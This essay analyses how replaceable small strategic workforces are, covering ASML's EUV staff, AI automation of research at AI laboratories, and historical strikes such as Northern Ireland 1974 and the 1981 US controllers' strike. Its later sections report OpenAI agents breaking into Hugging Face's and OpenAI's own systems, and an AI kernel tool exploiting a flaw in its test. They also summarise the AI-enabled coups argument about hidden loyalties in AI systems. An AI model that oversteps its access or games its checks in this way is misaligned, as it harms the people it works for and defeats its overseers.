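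Export restrictions constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips, according to Reuters' sources, but the sources didn't separate the effect of poorer service from that of the lack of new machines. Partial limits on service did not stop Chinese fabs from operating, and SMIC had produced 7-nanometer-class chips by 2022 with older equipment.

ASML has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so all the affected machines were older types. Older machines have no tin droplets or collector, and they have been around long enough for other people to learn to repair them. Around 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The company warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire someone else, though there is hardly anyone else to hire for EUV machines.

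ASML does not publish how often an EUV machine develops a fault that only ASML's staff can repair. If these faults occur at random, once every *m* months on average, the share of machines still working after *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/*m*). The table shows three possible values of *m*.

| Average time to a fault only ASML can fix | Working after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Half have stopped after |
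|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 61% | 22% | 5% | 1.4 months |
| 6 months | 85% | 61% | 37% | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 92% | 78% | 61% | 8.3 months |

The first row is probably too pessimistic for a company like TSMC, whose own engineers know the machines well and could take parts from broken ones to repair others. The last row may be too optimistic, since normal use alone would run down the stock of nozzles and collectors. A fair guess is that a large chipmaker would lose half its EUV capacity within two to eight months. It could use the remaining machines for the chips it valued most, and customers would also have one to three months' supply of finished accelerators.

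ASML (2025) assumes a 20-year working life for each of its systems when it estimates their emissions, but that doesn't contradict the guess. It bases this assumption partly on current service policies and contracts, and notes that EUV machines are too new to offer much history.

If ASML's service engineers alone stopped work, the company could send researchers and factory staff in their place. These staff know the machines but may be slow at repairs in a working fab, and their absence from their usual jobs would delay new machines or research. Arranging this partial cover might take a few weeks. Replacing several thousand service engineers with newcomers would probably take one to three years, and experienced people would have to train them.

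A strike in ASML's factories would take much longer to affect the supply of chips. Fabs would keep the 300 or so machines they had but go without 48 new ones a year, so after a year they would have about 14% fewer machines than with normal growth. A strike by researchers would take even longer to have an effect. ASML needed almost ten years to get its 0.55-aperture machine to full specification at a customer's site, and expects chipmakers to start using it in volume in 2027. If its researchers left now, the factories would keep building the machines they had already finished designing, and chipmakers might not feel the lack of a new design until the 2030s.

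### The years ASML needed

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented early images printed with extreme ultraviolet light in 1986. American national laboratories developed the optics and light sources further in the 1990s, with money from Intel and other chipmakers, and ASML joined the effort in 1999.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2001 | ASML builds its first working prototype |
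| 2006 | It delivers two demonstration machines to research centers |
| 2008 | AMD and IBM make a working test chip with one layer printed in EUV |
| 2013 | ASML introduces the machine platform that chipmakers still use |
| 2018 | It ships the first system for high-volume manufacturing |
| 2019 | The first commercial chips come out |

ASML took about seven years to get from a prototype to a working chip and another 11 to reach commercial production, even with its customers' help. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy shares in the company and to put €1.38 billion into its research.

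The light source caused much of the delay. Around 2010 it delivered roughly 10 watts of useful light, but chipmakers wanted about 250 to make the machines profitable. Engineers had to increase the power while keeping the extra tin from ruining the collector. They did not reach 250 watts in the laboratory until about 2017. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a source of 1,000 watts.

The 18 years are a poor estimate of how long it would take to replace ASML today. Some of those years went into questions that are now settled, such as whether tin plasma was a better light source than the alternatives. A new team would also start with far better commercial lasers and computers than existed in 2001.

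### China's attempt to copy the machine

China, a well-funded follower, is trying to develop EUV machines in less time than ASML took. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and was testing it. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and others confirmed some points. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

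The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match that size, then made the prototype many times larger to increase its power. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. A state institute in Changchun got EUV light through the optical system, but the system still needs a lot of refinement.

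The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The project began recruiting foreign-trained chip specialists in 2019, so it would take 9 to 11 years to produce its first working chips, including three to five years after the prototype. ASML took seven years to get from a prototype to working chips.

The two sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. The project recruited recently retired engineers born in China, gave some of them false names to use at work, and offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Lin Nan, who once led light-source technology at ASML, now runs a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Asia Times reports that Chinese media describe two groups developing light sources in parallel.

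The veterans work alongside less experienced people, including about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble components from ASML's EUV and older machines. A camera above each desk records their work. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer. Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers in total.

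Specialists disagree more about the date than about whether China can do it. In April 2025 Fouquet said China would need "many, many years", and analysts had commonly expected it to take a decade to catch up. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters it was undoubtedly technically feasible. He said progress would be meaningful if the light source was powerful and reliable enough and didn't create too much contamination. Those problems delayed ASML between its first test chip and its first commercial ones.

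If China made a working chip in 2028 or 2030, it would thus still be some way from commercial production. A hypothetical machine that prints 10 wafers an hour and is out of order half the time would average 5 an hour, while one of ASML's that ran 90% of the time would average 198. China would need about 40 such machines to match one of ASML's, before allowing for lower yields. A government that only wanted chips for its army and a few state laboratories might accept that cost, but no commercial chipmaker could.

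China's EUV project is an imperfect test of how long ASML would need to replace striking staff. China's task is harder in that it must also replace Zeiss, Trumpf and hundreds of other suppliers, and can't simply order parts. After a walkout, ASML would still have its suppliers, factories, drawings and software. But China has had help from some of ASML's own engineers. If ASML's whole EUV staff refused to work, the company could draw only on its files, its suppliers' engineers and any former employees who agreed to return.

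If ASML lost all its EUV staff, a new team would plausibly need five to ten years to match today's machine quality and output. The low end assumes that Zeiss and Trumpf keep operating and that several hundred former ASML engineers come back. Without those engineers, China's experience suggests it would take ten years or more. Existing machines would need repairs long before then, so the new team would probably have to learn to service them before building new ones.

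## How far AI systems replace these workers

The replacement times so far assume that an employer that loses its staff has to find other people. If AI systems could do the work, a company or government could replace its staff about as fast as it could start more copies of a model, and workers would lose most of the leverage they have from being able to refuse to work.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

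Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out a well-known version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought. They begin, as Sharp did, with a ruler's need for other people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has been able to seize power or keep it alone. Leaders have needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and these people have sometimes refused.
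2. AI systems may come to match or beat human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as military planning, weapons design, hacking and persuasion.
3. Many copies of such a system could then do the work of a very large staff.
4. A few people, such as the head of a laboratory or a government, could control the copies. They might make the systems openly loyal to one person, hide such a loyalty in them, or keep the most capable ones for themselves.
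5. A very small group could therefore seize power even if most of the people it would once have needed refused to help.

The argument holds only if AI reliably carries out orders many people would reject, and if everyone else lacks comparable AI or reacts too late. It is about systems more capable than today's, so present evidence can only show how close these premises are to being true.

Suppose a leader replaces 100,000 officials with AI but still depends on 1,000 engineers and technicians to keep it running. The power to refuse, including by striking, then passes to those 1,000 people, who lose it only if AI takes over their work too. Researchers are the obvious group to look at first, because AI laboratories use their best models internally before anyone else has them.

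### What the laboratories measure

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of production lines that company records attribute to Claude, and Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and other software produced some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

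A later measure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided a frontier laboratory's work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for automation. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without a person, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

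OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

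But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Agent time is also a poor measure of output, because an agent can spend a whole day on a bad idea.

Both companies measured themselves, and both sell the agents they were measuring.

### An outside estimate of the speedup

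METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 checking how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

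The result depends heavily on the method. Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning properly. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

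Anthropic's own rules for dangerous capabilities make a doubling of the pace an important threshold. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, two things have to be true:

- Overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

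Anthropic had not found such a doubling by the autumn. The documentation for its Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The company said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's interval includes values above and below two, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

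Work can go twice as fast and still depend heavily on people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

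### Why higher output need not mean fewer indispensable people

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and Anthropic's framing of it. Even if every employee was right, the company as a whole could still have sped up by a factor of only 1.9.

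The reason is a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 12 and *p* = 0.52, *S* is about 1.9. The two figures would therefore be consistent if roughly half of the process had become 12 times as fast and the other half had not changed. In that case, even infinitely fast agents would raise *S* only to about 2.1. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, but as the fast half gets faster, the overall pace depends more on whoever does the slow half.

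Checking what AI produces is part of the work that remains slow. Anthropic published a study of its own workforce in October 2026. In some teams, reading everything produced in interactive sessions with Claude would have taken more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

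Judgment is another part of the work. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had its models propose the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that Claude can often correct a mistake but seldom improves on a good decision, so a laboratory that lost its best researchers could not yet rely on Claude to make their decisions.

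Agents do better when someone else has chosen the problem and decided how to score it. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing, though the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

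Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. But it says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research.

Anthropic has not reduced its technical staff. Their share of the workforce fell from 61% to 56% in a year because sales, finance and recruiting grew faster. If this was roughly the year total headcount grew 2.7-fold, the technical staff grew about 2.5-fold (2.7 × 56 / 61). Their 56% share is also nearly twice the share that Revelio classes as engineers, so the estimate that 20% to 40% of Anthropic's employees work directly on models may be too low.

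Beginners fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical staff in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. Anthropic didn't run an experiment to establish the cause, and fast growth may explain some of the drop. Beginners become experts by working beside experienced colleagues, so if other laboratories also hire a smaller share of them, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit in five years.

AI can also make it harder or easier to replace the people who remain. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, they can't tell why, and they have lost track of their own work. A replacement would understand even less. But at OpenAI, agents are good at troubleshooting internal systems. Fewer researchers now ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. After a walkout, new staff could ask the same agents for help, which would partly make up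 for the loss of colleagues.

### A laboratory whose output per person triples

A hypothetical laboratory has 1,050 engineers and 150 senior researchers. To build a new frontier model, it needs at least 240 engineers to write code and run experiments, and 60 senior researchers to choose the experiments and judge the results, for a total of 300 people.

AI agents then make each engineer six times as productive but don't help the senior researchers. The minimum crew falls to 240 / 6 + 60 = 100 people, so output per person triples. The outside pool of engineers grows from 150 to 1,500, because people who have never worked at a frontier laboratory can do the job with the agents' help. The outside pool of senior researchers stays at 20. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone in the outside pools would accept a job and could start at once.

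| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers needed | 240 | 40 |
| Senior researchers needed | 60 | 60 |
| Engineers in the outside pool | 150 | 1,500 |
| Senior researchers in the outside pool | 20 | 20 |
| Engineers who must strike to stop the work | 961 of 1,050 | Not possible |
| Senior researchers who must strike to stop the work | 111 of 150 | 111 of 150 |

Before the change, the laboratory could hire 150 engineers and needed 90 of its own to stay, so a strike by 961 of its engineers would have stopped the work. Afterwards, it could replace every engineer. It still needed 60 senior researchers and could hire only 20, so it could not have continued if 111 of its current senior researchers had left.

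The senior researchers' position is secure only as long as AI doesn't help with judgment. If agents halved the number of senior researchers needed, from 60 to 30, then 141 of the 150 would have to strike to stop the work. If agents instead enabled 40 more outsiders to do the job, even a strike by all 150 would fail.

The growth of the outside pool is the least certain part of the example. Many people now have practice directing coding agents (Anthropic drew on sessions from about 235,000 people for one study of its Claude Code tool), but few of them have ever seen a large training run.

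### Chip factories, data centers and accelerator code

AI has changed physical work much more slowly. TSMC shipped about 12.9 million wafers in 2024 and 15 million in 2025, an increase of 16%, while its headcount grew by 8%. Wafers per employee rose by about 8%, a pace at which they would take around nine years to double. Fuller factories probably account for some of the gain, but newer processes require more steps per wafer, so the figure may also understate what automation has achieved.

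Leading-edge fabs had already automated wafer transport and much of the routine machine control. The remaining workers repair equipment and look for the causes of defects. AI can shorten that search, but a test batch still takes weeks to go through the fab, and a person still has to open the machine to repair it.

Software has taken over many decisions in data centers but few repairs. It handled nearly all the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but technicians still had to replace the broken parts. There is much less public evidence about repair robots. They probably haven't replaced many people yet, since Oracle is still preparing to train new technicians. Even if a robot could swap a standard server, people would still have to fix coolant leaks and failed breakers.

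AI has made much more progress with the code that runs on accelerators. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup of real training.

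Gains on code that experts have already tuned are much smaller. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system made one important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. These numbers are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time.

Someone also has to check that the faster code does the same job. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced in 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had made some kernels 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders soon found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and the company acknowledged the error. An employer without experienced kernel engineers might have believed the result and put the code into use.

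Among hardware specialists, Nvidia's software engineers probably stand to lose the most leverage. If moving a laboratory's code off CUDA takes 50 engineers a year and costs $50 million, agents that tripled those 50 engineers' output would cut the labor cost to about $17 million.

### Incidents that gave people more work

More capable agents can also create new work for a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions.

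OpenAI says its use of computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Researchers and engineers attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses, fixed the ones they found, and monitored agents more extensively. Until 6 August, most of the computing for experiments with Astra, then OpenAI's most capable unreleased model, went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. OpenAI hasn't published how many people it moved to this work, so we can't compare the time they spent with the time agents had saved.

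Routine monitoring takes few people relative to the number of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. If each took four hours to investigate, five people working 40-hour weeks could handle them all. Companies need far more people when the software misses something, as it did at OpenAI, and staff have to find out what happened and rebuild the systems that failed.

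On 7 August, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's computing for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips. If the staff of one project went on strike and refused to work on it, their employer could also use the chips for other projects, as long as their colleagues had other experiments to run.

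## Small strategic workforces that went on strike

No group of AI workers is known to have stopped work for long enough to show how an employer would cope. Power-station workers, oil workers and air traffic controllers have held strikes that long, some of them to stop a government from doing something. Such strikes in Northern Ireland in 1974 and Iran in 1978–79 ended with the fall of the government. The government won in the United States in 1981, Venezuela in 2002–03 and Spain in 2010.

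### Which workers should have power

In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike*, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone (1983) used "positional power" to mean the power a group has because of the harm it could do to everyone else. According to Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*, Perrone measured it with Italy's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A stoppage at a power station spreads to other industries because they all use electricity, while a stoppage in shoemaking does not, because shoemakers sell mostly to shoppers.

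Perrone expected positional power to make workers in industries like electricity earn more and strike more. He found some effect on wages but little on how often they went on strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to get them higher pay.

Perrone's measure assigns a clerk at an electricity company the same power as a turbine operator. A newer project, *Structural Leverage at Work*, applies the idea to occupations by combining American input-output tables with data on which occupations each industry employs. But input-output tables don't show how much stock customers hold or how soon someone else could do the strikers' work.

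The historian John Womack argues that a production process is weakest wherever one technology or workplace connects to another, such as where a truck meets a warehouse. Workers at these connections can stop production on both sides, whether or not they are skilled. His evidence comes from detailed histories of events such as the 1936–37 strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, which the workers won after they occupied one engine plant.

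Womack's idea is hard to test because he applies it so widely. PM Press' *Labor Power and Strategy* (2024), a review on his publisher's blog, criticizes him for also finding strategic positions among janitors and food service workers. Every employee does something the employer needs, and if that makes nearly all of them strategic, the theory can't predict which strikes will succeed.

Fox-Hodess (2023) raises a different objection in *No Magic Bullet*, based on her research on dockworkers. Colombia's government destroyed the dockworkers' powerful national union overnight when it privatized the ports in the early 1990s. The ports were still as important to trade, but the dockworkers could no longer use their position. Fox-Hodess also argues that a strike with wide effects is more likely to turn the public against the strikers and bring in the state. Workers with the strongest technical position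 may therefore be the weakest politically unless they have allies.

The sociologist Howard Kimeldorf argued in 2013 that American unions first took hold where employers found it hardest to bring in strikebreakers, because the work took scarce skills, was in a remote place or could not wait. Larger tests of this idea use strike records that the US Commissioner of Labor collected in the 1880s. *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) used them to analyze 4,528 strikes from 1881 to 1886 and found that strikers won at least some of their demands in 53% of them.

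Employers hired replacements in about 40% of strikes, which lowered the strikers' chance of success by about 33 percentage points. If nothing else differed, about 66% of strikes without replacements and 33% of strikes with them would have succeeded, for an overall rate of about 53%. No other factor in the analysis had as large an effect; a union's support, for example, raised the chance of success by about 14 points. Even a strike that every employee joined could fail if the employer found replacements.

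Policing also affected how much damage replacement workers did to a strike. Replacements cut the chance of success by 35 percentage points in New York, where police attacked pickets and escorted strikebreakers, and by 21 points in Chicago, where the mayor held the police back.

These figures don't prove that replacements caused the defeats, because an employer who expects to win anyway may be readier to hire them. But Rosenbloom's *Strikebreaking and the Labor Market in the United States, 1881-1894* examined a sample of over 2,000 strikes and found that the use of strikebreakers varied considerably between industries and did not follow the business cycle. That suggests the kind of work mattered more than how many people were unemployed, which fits Kimeldorf's argument.

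### Northern Ireland's power workers in 1974

In January 1974 Northern Ireland got a new government, the Executive. In it, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The Sunningdale Agreement behind it also provided for a Council of Ireland with the Republic. Many Protestants saw the council as a step toward a united Ireland, and in May a small committee, the Ulster Workers' Council, called a general strike.

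Only 10% of workers stayed away on the first day of the Ulster Workers' Council strike, according to The Irish News' *Legacy of UWC strike still felt 40 years on* (2014). But power workers had started four-hour blackouts at seven that morning, and several large factories closed by lunchtime for lack of electricity, according to The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike*. The factories' employees went home whether they supported the strike or not.

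Northern Ireland had few power workers. It had five power stations, and the largest, Ballylumford, probably had several hundred manual workers. According to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994), Billy Kelly, who led the power workers, had considered having them act alone. Harry Murray, a shipyard shop steward who led the Workers' Council, and Andy Tyrie, who commanded the largest Protestant paramilitary group, thought cutting the electricity supply would not be enough on its own. Tyrie's group had about 6,000 members. They and other paramilitaries blocked roads, hijacked buses and frightened people away from work.

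A politician who supported the strikers told the Northern Ireland Assembly that the system normally supplied 725 megawatts and that the strikers planned to cut it to about 400. By his account, industry used no more than a third of the total, so homes, farms, hospitals and other users needed at least 480 megawatts and would have been short of power even with every factory shut. On the sixth day, output was down to about a third of normal, or roughly 240 megawatts, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*.

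The government had no good substitute for the power workers. On the fourth day, officials told the Executive that the Army could not run the power stations on its own. Aveyard (2015), *‘We couldn't do a Prague’*, shows from government files that the Ministry of Defence needed up to seven days to bring military technicians over from England because the right people were hard to assemble. Very few of the soldiers already in the province could have operated a turbine, although Time's *The Protestants Strike for Power* maintains that Britain, with 16,500 troops there, could have taken over essential services at the start.

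The strike's leaders let some services continue by publishing a list of essential ones and issuing fuel permits, which made them look like a second government. When the Army took over 21 gas stations on the thirteenth day, it moved less fuel in the first few hours than the strikers' system had, according to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014), an account from a left-wing campaign group. The Workers' Council responded by withdrawing its help from all essential services and announcing that Ballylumford would shut down at midnight. A total blackout would have stopped the pumps at water and sewage plants. The head of the Executive, Brian Faulkner, resigned the next day.

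Many people who disliked the strike's methods agreed with its aim. In the British general election that February, 51% of Northern Ireland's vote had gone to unionists who opposed Sunningdale and 13% to unionists who supported it, according to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*. The British government also had an alternative that required little sacrifice. It could govern the province directly from London, and it did. The strikers brought down the Executive but didn't get the new Assembly elections they had demanded.

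A second strike in 1977 used the same strategy and failed. Its leaders wanted a return to majority rule and harsher action against the Irish Republican Army, so this time they needed the government to do something new. The government had begun planning for another strike within weeks of the first, and the workers at Ballylumford refused to join, though their jobs were as important as they had been three years earlier.

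### Iran's oil workers in 1978 and 1979

About 37,000 Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, during the revolution against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. By early November they had cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to between 1 and 1.5 million. Oil exports paid for much of the government's budget, including the army.

The Shah appointed a military government, which sent troops to the oilfields, arrested strike leaders, threatened others with dismissal and brought in navy technicians. Many workers went back, and production recovered to well over half its normal level for a few weeks. Most of the recovery probably came from the returning strikers, because the navy had few people who could run an oilfield. In December they walked out again. By the end of the month, production had fallen to a few hundred thousand barrels a day, less than a tenth of normal and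 too little even for Iran's own needs.

In January 1979 the leader of the revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini, sent a committee to ask the oil workers to produce enough for Iranian households. They agreed, although they had refused to do this for the Shah's generals. As in Northern Ireland, the strikers' side now decided who got fuel, and it could supply the public while denying the government its oil exports. The Shah left Iran on 16 January, and what remained of his government fell on 11 February.

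The oil workers were only partly responsible for the outcome. Civil servants, bank staff and many others were also on strike, millions of people had demonstrated, and soldiers were deserting. If only the oil workers had gone on strike, the government might have kept them working under guard, as it did for part of November.

### How the United States replaced its air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981, about 13,000 of the roughly 17,000 air traffic controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) walked out over pay, hours and retirement. Federal law forbade them to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and he dismissed 11,345 of the others.

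The FAA had spent more than a year preparing. It put together a replacement workforce from people who could start at once:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Supervisors | about 3,000 |
| Controllers who had not gone on strike | about 2,000 |
| Military controllers | about 900 |
| Total | about 5,900 |

That was about 35% of the old workforce, but within a week or so the airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedule. On those numbers, each controller handled about twice as many flights as before (0.75 / 0.35 ≈ 2.1). The remaining staff worked much longer weeks. The FAA also closed dozens of small control towers, limited private flying, kept more distance between planes and held them on the ground until the airspace ahead was clear.

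Most of the replacement crew already worked for the FAA, and many supervisors had once been controllers. The military supplied less than a sixth of the crew. The strikers had shown that the FAA needed controllers, but it could run a reduced service with fewer of them.

Replacing the rest took far longer. Tens of thousands of people applied for the jobs, but a controller needs months at the FAA's academy and then usually two years or more of practice at a particular site. The government had promised to restore normal staffing in two years, but it took closer to ten. Flights at the busiest airports stayed under special limits for about two years. Breaking the strike probably cost more than meeting the union's demands would have.

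Reagan was willing to accept that. He presented the strike as a matter of law, and most of the public supported him. The controllers also got little help from other aviation workers. Airline pilots and ground staff kept working, and Canadian controllers refused to handle some American flights for about two days before giving up. The government soon stripped the controllers' union of its right to represent them. It also barred most of the dismissed strikers from the FAA until 1993, although they were experienced controllers it could have rehired.

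### How Venezuela restarted its oil company

In December 2002, business leaders, a trade union federation and much of the management of the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), used a strike to try to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or call early elections. PDVSA had almost 40,000 employees. Most of its senior managers and a large share of its engineers joined the strike, while many manual workers stayed on the job.

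The stoppage was more disruptive than the American one. Oil production fell from about 3 million barrels a day to a low of less than 200,000. Tanker captains anchored their ships, and Venezuela, one of the world's largest oil exporters, had to import gasoline. Staff at Intesa, a joint venture with an American company that ran most of PDVSA's computer systems, also stopped work. Loyal employees had to run some equipment by hand until they regained control of the software.

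Chávez rebuilt the company gradually. Soldiers guarded the plants, and the navy and substitute crews moved the tankers. Retired employees came back, and technicians and manual workers who had stayed took over from absent managers. They started with the easiest wells.

| Date | Oil production, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | about 3 million |
| Late December 2002 | under 200,000 at the lowest |
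| Late January 2003 | about 1 million |
| Spring 2003 | about 2.5 million by outside estimates, 3 million or more by the government's |

The strike collapsed in early February. Chávez dismissed more than 18,000 people, nearly half of PDVSA's workforce. By outside estimates, the company had recovered more than 80% of its production within about five months, without the staff who had been running it.

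If production was 2 million barrels a day below normal for 100 days, Venezuela lost 200 million barrels, worth about $5 billion at $25 a barrel. Its economy was about 25% smaller in the first quarter of 2003 than a year earlier. Old wells lost pressure while they were shut, and analysts estimated that the country permanently lost several hundred thousand barrels a day of capacity. Many of the dismissed engineers found jobs in Colombia, Canada and elsewhere. Production never securely returned to its old level, although underinvestment and political interference in later years make it hard to say how much of the shortfall the dismissals caused.

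So PDVSA's experts were hard to replace if the aim was to run the company well. But Chávez only needed enough oil to stay in power, and within weeks less experienced people could produce that much.

### How Spain got its controllers back in a day

Spain had about 2,300 air traffic controllers in 2010. On 3 December, at the start of a long holiday weekend, the government approved new rules on their working hours, and most of those on duty left their posts or reported sick. Spain closed nearly all its airspace, which stranded more than 600,000 passengers.

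Spain's government forced the striking air traffic controllers back to work rather than trying to replace them. It gave the military control of air traffic on the night of the walkout, and the next day it declared a state of alarm, the first since the country's return to democracy. This put the controllers under military authority, so anyone who refused to work risked prison under military law. The controllers returned within about 24 hours of walking out. The government kept the state of alarm until January.

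Fox-Hodess quotes Womack as warning that if a strike takes the country by surprise and everybody is against it, the government can find civilian or military replacements within a week. Spain needed only a day because it forced the strikers back to work instead of replacing them.

Threats don't always work so quickly. Most American controllers ignored Reagan's deadline and lost their careers. The Iranian oil workers gave way in November but went on strike again in December. Spain's controllers were highly paid, had ruined many people's holidays and had no obvious allies, so they had little reason to expect support if they went to prison.

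### What stockpiles can do

The strikes at control towers and power stations took effect at once because flights can't be stored and power stations can't store much electricity. Coal can be stockpiled. Britain's miners were far too numerous to count as a small strategic group, but their strikes show how much difference a large stockpile makes.

In January 1972 about 280,000 British miners went on strike for higher pay. Power stations had coal in stock, but pickets stopped deliveries of more coal and other supplies the stations needed. After a month the government declared a state of emergency and cut off electricity to homes and factories in rotation. The miners went back to work after seven weeks with a large raise.

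By March 1984, when the next long strike began, the government had built up very large stocks of coal, many of them at power stations, where pickets could not easily block them. Power stations burned more oil, and miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike lasted almost a year without causing power cuts, and the miners returned without an agreement. The government had spent billions of pounds withstanding the strike, and the finance minister, Nigel Lawson, defended the spending as a worthwhile investment.

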